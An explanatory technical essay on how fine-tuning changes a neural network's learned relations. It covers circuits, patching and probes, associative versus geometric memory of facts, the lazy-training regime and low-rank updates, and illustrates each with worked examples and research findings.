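# What fine-tuning can and cannot change in a neural network's learned relations

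## Networks, fine-tuning and what counts as a link or a structure

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after a first, much larger round of training. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a chat assistant, teach it a specialist task, or stop it from producing harmful text. Fine-tuning usually changes the model's outputs, but its effect inside the network is less clear. For example, a network that has learned which cities lie in which countries holds that knowledge in some form. Fine-tuning might add parts to that form, remove parts of it, or change only how strongly each part affects the output.

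### Transformers, weights and activations

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

Two kinds of component change the hidden state. Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head computes a weight for each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's hidden state. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. Both kinds add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so an MLP layer turns a hidden state *h* into *h* + MLP(*h*). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes this running sum as a communication channel between layers, since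 whatever layer 5 adds is still available to a head in layer 20. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights are the numbers that determine what each head and MLP computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations, including the hidden states, are the numbers the network computes for one input. For example, Elin Berg is an invented Swedish architect. A user who types "Elin Berg has moved to Japan" into a prompt changes the activations, and the model can use the news only while that sentence remains in its input. A developer who fine-tunes the model on the same sentence changes the weights, and the news can then affect every later conversation.

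In pretraining, the first round of training, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning repeats this process on less data, and *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that the steps are often ten to a thousand times smaller. Fine-tuning can have several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models trained first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), pretraining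 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens and an intermediate phase used another 150 billion, while all the fine-tuning for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, less than one percent of the total.

### Facts, links and structures

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Elin Berg, lives in, Japan). The same relation maps many subjects to their objects. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, pretraining a one-layer transformer produces features for such triples in its MLP.

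The triple describes the fact but not how a network stores it. A network might hold a separate entry for each fact, as in a lookup table, or it might give people and places positions in a shared space from which their relations follow. A link is a learned association that makes one item raise or lower the probability of another, as "Elin Berg" might raise the probability of "Japan". A relational structure is an arrangement of many items in the hidden states from which later layers or an outside observer can recover relations between them, including relations that no training text stated.

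### Circuits, patching and probes

Researchers mainly use three tools to find links and structures inside a network. The first is the circuit, the subset of components and the connections between them that produces a given behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which attention heads and MLPs are the nodes of a graph, an edge runs from one node to another when the first's output contributes to the second's input, and a circuit is a subgraph that suffices for the behaviour. A much-studied case is indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

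A circuit explains one behaviour on one set of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same task behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task, but also look much alike across unrelated tasks, because most of them contain the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also varied between examples of the same task.

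*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method for testing what causes a model's output. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

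Copying activations from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give different results when either of two heads can do a job alone, because restoring one brings the behaviour back but disabling one does no damage. Similarly, in real models, when researchers disable a main head in the indirect-object circuit, a backup head takes over part of its work. Patching can also miss components the model depends on. A component that registers only that the answer must be a place behaves identically for the Louvre and the Colosseum, so swapping its activations between the two prompts has no effect.

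Researchers test what information hidden states contain by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from those states. For example, in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) give a model prompts such as "Paris is located in" and train a probe to predict the continent from the hidden state at "Paris". They then score the probe on places absent from the probe's training set.

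A successful probe can mislead because it may have memorised its training items. A standard check, described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and see how much worse it does. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split the hidden states into features (directions that each stand for some property) and deleted them in groups. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements. Deleting the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped it on 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped it on 1 percent.

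### What "reweighting" can mean

Fine-tuning creates no new connections in a neural network in the literal sense. The architecture fixes in advance which components can affect which, and because every component adds to the same running sum, every later layer already receives input from every earlier one. Fine-tuning only changes the numbers on these connections, even with low-rank updates, a popular way of restricting the change to a few directions. Pretraining also only changes numbers, starting from random ones. At the level of single weights, all learning is therefore reweighting, so saying that fine-tuning "only reweights" is true but doesn't distinguish it from pretraining.

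In a circuit, reweighting means that the same components drive one another as before, with larger or smaller effects. The alternative is that a component or connection that made no difference to the behaviour now helps produce it. Circuit diagrams can make this distinction look sharper than it is. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) score every edge by its estimated influence on the output and keep the top 5 percent, so an "added" edge is an existing connection whose score has risen past the cutoff. That score may have risen from zero or from just below the cutoff. Crossing a threshold can mean little. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that over the second half of one language model's training, the smallest set of heads that passed their threshold went from two to three and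 back to two, while accuracy stayed the same. The size of the change in an edge's score is therefore better evidence than whether the edge appears in a diagram.

At the level of representations, structure is how items are arranged relative to one another in the hidden states. Reweighting would make existing features more or less active without changing that arrangement. A structural change would move items relative to each other or give meaning to a direction that previously had none. Representations need to be measured separately from a model's answers, because a model can state a fact correctly without encoding it in a form that a linear probe can recover. Mehri and Schütze compared the two measures across eleven models and 70 relations. They found that how well a probe could recover a relation before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether a model could build on that relation than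 how accurately the model stated it.

The last level is behaviour, meaning the outputs for given inputs. Any fine-tuning that works changes behaviour, whatever has happened underneath.

### One new fact at each level

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several wordings of the news that Elin Berg has moved to Japan, and the model's completion of "Elin Berg lives in" changes from "Sweden" to "Japan".

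This could be an old link made stronger. Perhaps the pretraining text included a few articles about her buildings in Osaka, so her name already made "Japan" slightly more likely. Fine-tuning would then strengthen that association and weaken the one with Sweden. Patching would show the same components at work in both models, with larger effects for "Japan" after fine-tuning. A probe for country on the hidden state at her name might have ranked Japan second before fine-tuning and would rank it first now. The change could even be entirely in the last layers, which turn hidden states into words, and leave the hidden state at her name unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of six open base models with their fine-tuned versions, describes a broadly similar change in how models read out what they represent.

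Fine-tuning can also create a new link. Suppose nothing in pretraining connected a woman with Japan, so no component turned her name into anything Japanese. After fine-tuning, one does. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied a similar case. They fine-tuned models on sentences like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. To find where the fact was stored, they gave one component of the base model its fine-tuned weights and checked whether the answer improved. In OLMo-7b, an earlier open model, the important changes were in MLPs in the early-middle layers, acting on the tokens of the name. Later components, which already connected Tokyo with Japanese, then produced the answer.

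A new link of this kind may leave the circuit diagram unchanged, because the MLP block keeps its position and edges and only the mapping inside it gains an entry. New links can also work along more than one route. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* found that models retrieve fine-tuned facts both by adding the information while they process the person's name and by recalling it at the last token before the answer. Some models needed both routes, while one was enough for others.

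A changed structure involves more than one association. In the base model, Elin Berg's hidden state might lie among those of other people in Sweden, in a region from which later layers can recover currency, time zone and the side of the road people drive on. If fine-tuning moves her hidden state to the region for people in Japan, all of these change together, though the training sentences mentioned none of them. Even then, the regions keep the same arrangement and only her position changes. Fine-tuning would change the arrangement itself if, for example, it added a direction, which the model lacked before, that separates people who live abroad from people who live where they were born. Thousands of facts about people moving might produce such a direction, but a single fact could hardly do so.

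All three changes make the model end the sentence with "Japan". Further questions narrow down the explanation. For example, if the model now gives the yen as her currency, it has more than an isolated link between two words. But a strengthened old link, a new link that feeds into old machinery, or a move on the map could each produce that answer. It is just as hard to tell why "Sweden" disappeared, because a deleted link and a suppressed one look the same until someone tries to restore it.

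More input-output tests do not always reveal how a network works internally. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) to track whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also built two networks with different internal wiring whose output probabilities are identical for every input at a given delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording a single internal unit does so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

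### Two answers

One view is that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what pretraining has built. Jain and colleagues considered three things fine-tuning could do to an unwanted ability: delete it, cover it with a small added transformation they called a "wrapper", or amplify some other ability in its place. Deletion was rare in their experiments. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a study of how models keep track of which object is where, reports that models use mainly the same circuit before and after fine-tuning. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, on the indirect-object task, fine-tuning strengthened components and added copies of old ones but created no new mechanism. If this view is right in general, circuits should keep their parts, the arrangement of hidden states should survive, and abilities that seem lost should return after little further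 training.

The opposing view is that fine-tuning can build and remove structure when a task requires it, and that the tasks in the studies above required little of either. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-2, an older model common in this research, already gets about 98 percent of indirect-object prompts right before fine-tuning, which leaves almost nothing to build. They chose arithmetic and other mathematical tasks on which the base models did badly. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new circuit. On this view, the further a task is from what the base model can already do, the more of the fine-tuned behaviour should depend on connections that contributed little or nothing before.

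## Two ways a network can store relations between facts

How fine-tuning can change a network's relations depends partly on where the network stores them. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of storage. In associative memory, the network gives each item an arbitrary vector and records the links between items in a weight matrix, like a table listing which towns have a direct road between them. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves encode the links. The network places linked items close together, as on a map, and the positions also show roughly how far apart two items are when they aren't directly linked.

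### The two formulas

Both formulas give a score for predicting item *v* after item *u*. Write φ(*u*) for the embedding of *u*, meaning its vector before the first layer. In associative memory the score is

score(*u*, *v*) = φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* φ(*v*), where *W* is the sum of φ(*a*)φ(*b*)ᵀ over all linked pairs (*a*, *b*).

Each term φ(*a*)φ(*b*)ᵀ is a matrix that responds only to the pair (*a*, *b*), provided the vectors of different items are at right angles. Random vectors with many dimensions are close enough to right angles for this to work. The vectors serve as lookup labels and don't by themselves show which items are linked.

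In geometric memory the score is just the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they are long and point in similar directions:

score(*u*, *v*) = φ(*u*) · φ(*v*).

Without a table, training has to find positions that give linked items high scores. These positions constrain one another. If item 1 is close to item 2, and item 2 is close to item 3, then item 1 can't be very far from item 3, even if no training example mentions items 1 and 3 together.

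These are the simplest cases. A real network has many layers between its input and output vectors, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two forms of storage in such a network.

### A chain of four items

For four items linked in a chain, 1-2-3-4, the adjacency matrix has a row and a column for each item, with a 1 where two items are linked and a 0 elsewhere. If the items' vectors are the simplest ones at right angles, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, then *W* is exactly this matrix. The pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (1,4) score 1, 0 and 0, so items 3 and 4 are equally unrelated to item 1 in this matrix.

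A geometric memory can get its positions from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per item, that the matrix multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is 1.62, and its eigenvector is (0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37), which is higher for the items in the middle. The next is 0.62, with eigenvector (0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60), which falls from positive at one end of the chain to negative at the other. Each item's two coordinates are its entries in these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. This places item 1 at (0.47, 0.47), item 2 at (0.77, 0.29), item 3 at (0.77, −0.29) and item 4 at (0.47, −0.47). The dot products of item 1 with items 2, 3 and 4 are about 0.50, 0.22 and 0, so the score falls with distance along the chain, although the matrix lists only direct links.

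Adding a link between 1 and 4 closes the chain into a ring. This changes only two entries in the table, (1,4) and (4,1), but the top eigenvector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so every item shifts. The second-largest eigenvalue drops to 0, so its eigenvector contributes nothing.

| Pair | Table, chain | Map, chain | Table, ring | Map, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2-3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
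| 3-4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1-3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2-4 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1-4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The scores for 1-3 and 2-4 more than double, though the new link involves neither pair. All four items are now at the same point, so the map no longer distinguishes neighbours from opposite corners. This collapse is partly due to the example's small size. The networks that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained follow the eigenvectors of a related matrix, the graph Laplacian, which also takes account of how many links each item has. These eigenvectors spread the items of a larger ring around a circle. The example also compares two finished arrangements, whereas a few training steps on one new link might stop anywhere between them. But eigenvectors depend on the whole matrix, so on a map, changing one link generally affects items that the link doesn't connect.

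### The path-star experiment

To find out which form of storage networks use, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on a path-star graph, whose arms all start at one central node and never meet again. Their graphs had 5,000 arms of length 5, 10,000 arms of length 6, and 10,000 arms of length 10. Each node was a token with no meaning of its own.

The model was trained on two kinds of example. One kind gave a single link, a node followed by its neighbour, in both directions. The other gave the node at the end of an arm (the leaf) and required the model to produce the whole path from the centre to that leaf. The path examples covered 75 percent of the arms. For the remaining arms, the training data included every link but never the path, and the test was whether the model could produce that path from the leaf.

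The first step out from the centre is the hard one, because the model must choose among thousands of arms when given only a leaf several links away. The later steps only require following links outward. Accuracy on unseen leaves varied with the size of the graph and reached up to 100 percent, whereas guessing the first step would succeed once in 5,000 or 10,000 tries. The model also learned the first step when only that step counted in training, again with up to 100 percent accuracy on unseen leaves.

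This success is hard to explain if the model stores relations as a table. It would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then the predecessor of that, and so on back to the centre, up to ten times, with no feedback on the intermediate lookups. Almost every wrong combination of lookups produces the same error, so training has no signal for how to adjust the weights. With a map that places all the nodes on an arm close together, the model only has to pick the centre's neighbour that is nearest the leaf, which takes one step.

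The trained vectors fit this account. An arm's leaf and first node lay closer to each other than to those of other arms, including on arms whose paths the model had never seen. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, so the embeddings could not form a map, the same transformer still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. The frozen model might have built a map in a later layer, so its failure is only indirect evidence against tables. The approach also worked on graphs that branch at every node, though less well.

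Bachmann and Nagarajan, who devised the task in 2024, put a small new graph in each prompt instead of storing one large graph in the weights, and their models did no better than guessing. The contrast between the two versions is weaker than it first looked, because Frydenlund, in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, found other settings in which models can learn the prompt version.

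### Why the geometry is hard to explain

A map also appeared when the researchers trained the network only on single links, without path examples, though it was weaker in the transformer. They then fine-tuned a model trained this way on the first-step task, and it reached high accuracy on unseen paths. This is a small, clean case of fine-tuning using relations that were not explicit in the earlier training data. Accuracy then collapsed as fine-tuning continued. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the known tendency of fine-tuning to damage stored knowledge. They did not trace whether the vectors had moved or the later layers had stopped using them properly.

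The same architectures can also fit a table, since they memorised every link on small graphs with their vectors frozen. A table is also easier to learn. In a wide enough network, it formed within two training steps, while the map took a hundred or more.

The remaining idea is that training drifts towards the more compact solution, but a map saves little or no space when a graph has about as many links as items. To store a ring of 16 items in one direction, a table needs a 4-bit label for each item's neighbour, or 64 bits in total. A map with two coordinates per item and eight possible values for each coordinate needs 96 bits.

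Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a partial answer by studying a much simpler network that consists only of the item vectors, so it has no matrix to store a table in. Gradient descent gradually shrinks the parts of the vectors that lie along the lower eigenvectors, leaving those that describe the overall shape of the graph. This happens even when the vectors have more dimensions than there are items. The result explains what the map looks like, but not why a deeper network learns a map rather than a table. The transformers' maps were less orderly than the simple network's, which the researchers suspect is because transformers mix the two forms of storage.

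Training settings affect the mixture. On a small ring graph, a network that started with large vectors and learned in small steps formed a pure table. Larger steps, or a stronger penalty on large weights, produced a map from the same starting vectors. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps, so it might tend to store new facts as table entries. But these networks all started from random vectors, and a network that already has a map may behave differently.

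### Storing many relations in one vector

The path-star graph has only one kind of link, whereas facts about a person involve several, such as birthplace, employer and native language. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study the case of several relations in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They assume *N* subjects and *R* relations, where each relation matches subjects to answers one-to-one and at random, so no fact helps to predict another. They prove that a one-layer transformer with a small MLP can store all *N* × *R* facts using vectors of only 6*R* log *N* + 1 dimensions. Going from a thousand subjects to a million doubles log *N*, so it only about doubles the number of dimensions.

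In this construction, a subject's vector consists of *R* blocks, each holding a code for the answer to one relation. The MLP stores no facts. It identifies the relation in the question and lets the matching block through. This reduces the number of MLP and attention weights, but the network still has about as many parameters in total as a table, because each subject needs its own vector. Tables also use their space efficiently. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites work showing that a shallow transformer can combine associative memories in its attention and MLP weights to store facts nearly in proportion to its parameter count.

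The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. With 16 relations, the models memorised everything once their vectors had 128 dimensions, while models with frozen random vectors needed 512. They then froze a trained MLP, invented new random facts, and set the subject vectors to encode them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which it could not have done if it had only stored a table of the old ones.

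When the vectors were too short to hold everything, about four in five errors gave the answer for the right subject but the wrong relation, such as a person's birthplace instead of their employer. Among models of similar accuracy, these errors made up 84 percent of all errors with learned vectors and 39 percent with frozen ones.

This geometry differs from the path-star map. A subject's vector lists only that subject's answers, and because the facts are random, it contains no information about other subjects. Chained questions, such as who employs someone's mother, therefore require a larger network. To answer *k* steps at once without writing out the intermediate answers, the paper's constructions need either an MLP whose width grows with the number of facts or vectors whose length grows as *R* to the power *k*, where *R* is the number of relations. For ten relations and three steps, *R*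 to the power *k* is 1,000. The path-star graph avoids this growth because every node on an arm has the same first step.

### Evidence from language models

Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that their experiments are limited to meaningless symbols, a few graph shapes and models trained from scratch. Similar arrangements do exist in large language models. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) plot the hidden states of Llama-3.1-405B for the months of the year and the days of the week, and both form rings. But ordinary text is full of clues about the order of the months, so these rings need not have come from memorising isolated pairs.

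More systematic evidence comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether one simple function per relation can stand in for the many layers that turn a subject into an answer. For "plays the instrument", for example, the function should turn the hidden state for Miles Davis into the one that produces "trumpet", and do the same for other musicians. They used an affine map, which multiplies the subject's hidden state **s** by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

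**o** ≈ β*W***s** + **b**.

Here **o** is the final hidden state and β is a scaling constant, fixed once per model. To get *W*, the researchers measured how **o** responds to tiny changes in **s** and averaged the result over eight examples of the relation. They did not train the map to produce the right answers.

They built maps for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an early open language model, and tested them on new subjects that the model already answered correctly. For 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. But when the task was to name a company's chief executive, no linear method they tried matched the model on more than 6 percent of companies, though GPT-J answered correctly for 69 of them. The maps tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers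 to encode at a single layer.

The maps also help to show what information the model uses. By inverting the map for instruments, the researchers could calculate how to change the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". Such changes usually worked for relations whose maps matched the model well. The maps could also recover correct answers when the model's output was wrong. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always repeated it. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct 2 percent of the time, and the map's was correct 54 percent of the time. So a wrong output does not show that the relation has been lost from the hidden states.

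Ravfogel and colleagues used trained probes and found a similar pattern in five newer models. On a standard set of facts from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right answer first for 53 to 55 percent of facts, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected.

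Neither result shows that language models store facts geometrically. In both studies the relations were easiest to read from hidden states well into the network and harder from the input embeddings. The early MLP layers could produce this pattern by looking up facts about a person in a table and adding them to the hidden state, from which later layers read them linearly. Hernandez and colleagues describe the early layers in much this way. A language model may therefore use tables to build a structured hidden state.

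### What each form predicts when one fact changes

Adding a link from *a* to *b* to a table means adding φ(*a*)φ(*b*)ᵀ to *W*. The score of any other pair (*u*, *v*) then changes by (φ(*u*) · φ(*a*)) × (φ(*b*) · φ(*v*)), which is zero if the vectors are at right angles. In that case every other entry stays the same, including any that should change with the edit. If a table has separate entries for Elin Berg's country and currency, changing the country to Japan leaves her currency as the Swedish krona. Her currency would change only if the network works it out by looking up her country first. Where vectors overlap, side effects should fall on items whose vectors resemble those of the edited pair. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict which facts in a language model an edit will disturb.

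When a network stores relations as a map, changing one fact moves items and so changes other relations too. Some of those changes will be correct consequences of the new fact, and others will be errors, like the false closeness of items 1 and 3 in the ring. Nishi and colleagues found such distortion when they edited small transformers that had learned ring-shaped arrangements. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that geometric storage will make editing and unlearning harder, but did not test this.

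However, changes don't always spread when facts are stored in the vectors. In the networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, changing the part of a subject's hidden state that held one answer switched that answer and largely left the subject's other answers alone. Changes spread when several facts depend on the same position, as on the path-star map. Every subject depends on the MLP that selects the answer, so a change there could disturb facts about all of them. Unless the developer freezes some of the weights, ordinary fine-tuning on a single sentence about Elin Berg can alter her tokens' vectors, any table entries about her and the shared layers that read them, all in the same step.

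## What a weight update can change in principle

Each training step shifts a weight in proportion to the error, the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that weight) and the learning rate (a number the developer chooses). Even in a network with a single neuron, one step can change both the strength of a feature and the feature itself.

### One step in a one-neuron network

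Let the network compute

*f*(*x*) = *a* · max(0, *w* · *x*),

where the input *x* and the weight *w* are pairs of numbers. The weight *w* determines which inputs activate the neuron, so it defines the feature. The weight *a* determines how strongly the feature affects the output. Suppose pretraining has left *a* = 1 and *w* = (1, 0). The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) then both give an output of 1, because *w* ignores the second number. Fine-tuning now supplies the targets 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1).

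| Weights | Output for (1, 0), target 1 | Output for (1, 1), target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: *a* = 1, *w* = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Best change to *a* alone: *a* = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Change to *w* alone: *w* = (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| One gradient step on all weights | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Many small gradient steps: *a* = 1.19, *w* = (0.84, 0.84) | 1 | 2 |

Changing *a* alone is reweighting. The two inputs always get the same output, so at best that output misses both targets by 0.5. Changing *w* to (1, 1) changes the feature by making the neuron respond to the second number, and both outputs are then correct.

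Gradient descent changes both *a* and *w*. At first, only (1, 1) has an error, and its output rises equally fast with *a* and with each part of *w*, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 increases all three numbers by 0.1, to *a* = 1.1 and *w* = (1.1, 0.1). This also raises the output for (1, 0) from its correct value of 1 to 1.21, because both inputs use the same weights. Later steps correct this error, and by the end *w* has turned 45 degrees and *a* has risen by about a fifth.

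A gradient step can also fail to make changes that the weights would allow. The input (−1, 0) gives *w* · *x* = −1, which the max function turns into 0. Small changes to *a* or *w* leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero, and training on this input alone leaves the weights unchanged, whatever the target.

### The lazy regime

For small weight changes, the output moves by roughly the gradient times the change:

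*f*(*x*; θ + Δθ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ) · Δθ,

where θ stands for all the weights. In the example, this predicts increases of 0.2 and 0.3 after one step, and the true increases are 0.21 and 0.32. The gap arises because *a* and *w* change together, and it grows as they move further.

Every network follows this linear approximation at the start of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the approximation stays accurate until training stops. The gradients then hardly change, so each input keeps the features that the base model's gradients gave it, and training changes only how the model combines them. When the gradients change substantially, researchers call it feature learning, or the rich regime.

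The theory of lazy training uses a table called the neural tangent kernel, whose entry for two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny update. In the one-neuron network, the entry for (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 2, and the entry for (1, 1) with itself is 3. Training on (1, 1) therefore moves the output for (1, 0) two-thirds as far as the output for (1, 1), which matches the predicted increases of 0.2 and 0.3.

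A lazy network can still learn new data. If the table of gradient similarities between training examples is positive definite, some weight change can correct any combination of errors on those examples. But the effect on other inputs depends on similarities that the base model already had. If lazy fine-tuning teaches a model that Elin Berg lives in Japan, its answer about her currency moves towards the yen only to the extent that the base model's gradients for the two answers already overlap.

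### What pushes fine-tuning towards each regime

For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a simple test. Training is lazy when

(distance from the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is far below 1. The slope is the size of the gradients, and the curvature is how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. A model that is already close to the target needs only a small change, which it can make before its gradients shift. The difference between the network and its linear approximation can also build up over time, and one of their bounds on it grows with the square of the number of steps.

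Width matters because small changes in many neurons can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose 10,000 neurons feed one output through weights of size 1/100. To raise the output by 1, each neuron's activation has to change by only 1/100, since 10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1. With output weights of 1/10,000, each activation would have to change by a full unit, so the features would change too. Width therefore makes training lazy only when the weights are scaled suitably.

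*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to pretrained models. It proves that fine-tuning becomes lazy as the model gets wider if the base model's error on the new task also shrinks to zero and some other conditions hold. The error condition should hold for tasks that resemble pretraining, such as filling in a missing word. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also proves that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide networks with pretrained weights, including transformers.

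The clearest evidence on the learning rate comes from *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026). They fine-tuned four base models of about one billion parameters on assistant dialogues at several learning rates, and compared the models at the same training loss. Higher rates rotated the main directions of the hidden states further from those of the base model and lowered scores more on six tests of general ability. Within a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but each increase in step size lowered the loss by less. Large steps therefore cause more rotation for the same improvement. The rotation shows that features moved, but not whether they now represent any new relation.

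The sizes of the starting weights also affect what fine-tuning learns. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified network exactly. Fine-tuning this network behaves as if there were a penalty for using each feature, and in most settings the penalty is smaller for features that pretraining used more. Some starting weights make fine-tuning reuse the old features without refining them, while others make it learn a small set of features regardless of pretraining. Relatively small starting weights in the earlier layer allow the network to keep useful features and continue to refine them. The sizes of the starting weights also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. However, the theory assumes that the final layer is reset before fine-tuning, whereas developers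 usually keep a language model's final layer.

### Whether real fine-tuning is lazy

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, an early language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked whether a predictor built from the base model's kernel could match fine-tuning, whether the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed similar during fine-tuning. The kernel predictor came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and the other two conditions also held on eight of those 12.

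The failures mostly fit the theory. On a question-classification task, the prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little indication of what to fill in. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80 percent accuracy and the kernel predictor 56 percent. On a news-topic task, the kernel predictor did well, but fine-tuning often wasn't lazy. The researchers attribute this to the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was too high for lazy training. So even when fixed features are enough for a task, ordinary tuning may still change them.

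The datasets were small, and the researchers chose the pass marks by hand. Later results on larger models are mixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but kept almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the original and fine-tuned kernels. It concludes that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing feature directions. But cosine similarity can be high even when a feature changes a lot. In the one-neuron network, the kernels before and after training have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, although *w* has turned through 45 degrees. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning does not always become linear by itself, and adds a regularisation term to make it linear.

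*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers stays in the lazy regime. If so, the model would generalise well on problems that match the base model's kernel and poorly on those that need new features. This hypothesis about why some problems remain hard still needs a direct test of whether the features stay fixed.

### Low-rank updates

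A low-rank update keeps the original weight matrix *W* frozen and trains an added matrix *BA*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is the rank. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, *W* contains about 17 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain 8,192 for each unit of rank.

A rank-one update adds a matrix that is the product of a column **b** and a row **a**. When the layer receives a hidden state **h**, its output changes by **b**(**a** · **h**), which is **b** scaled by how far **h** points along **a**. The update therefore connects one input direction to one output direction. A single link in an associative memory has the same form, and some model-editing methods use a rank-one update to change one fact.

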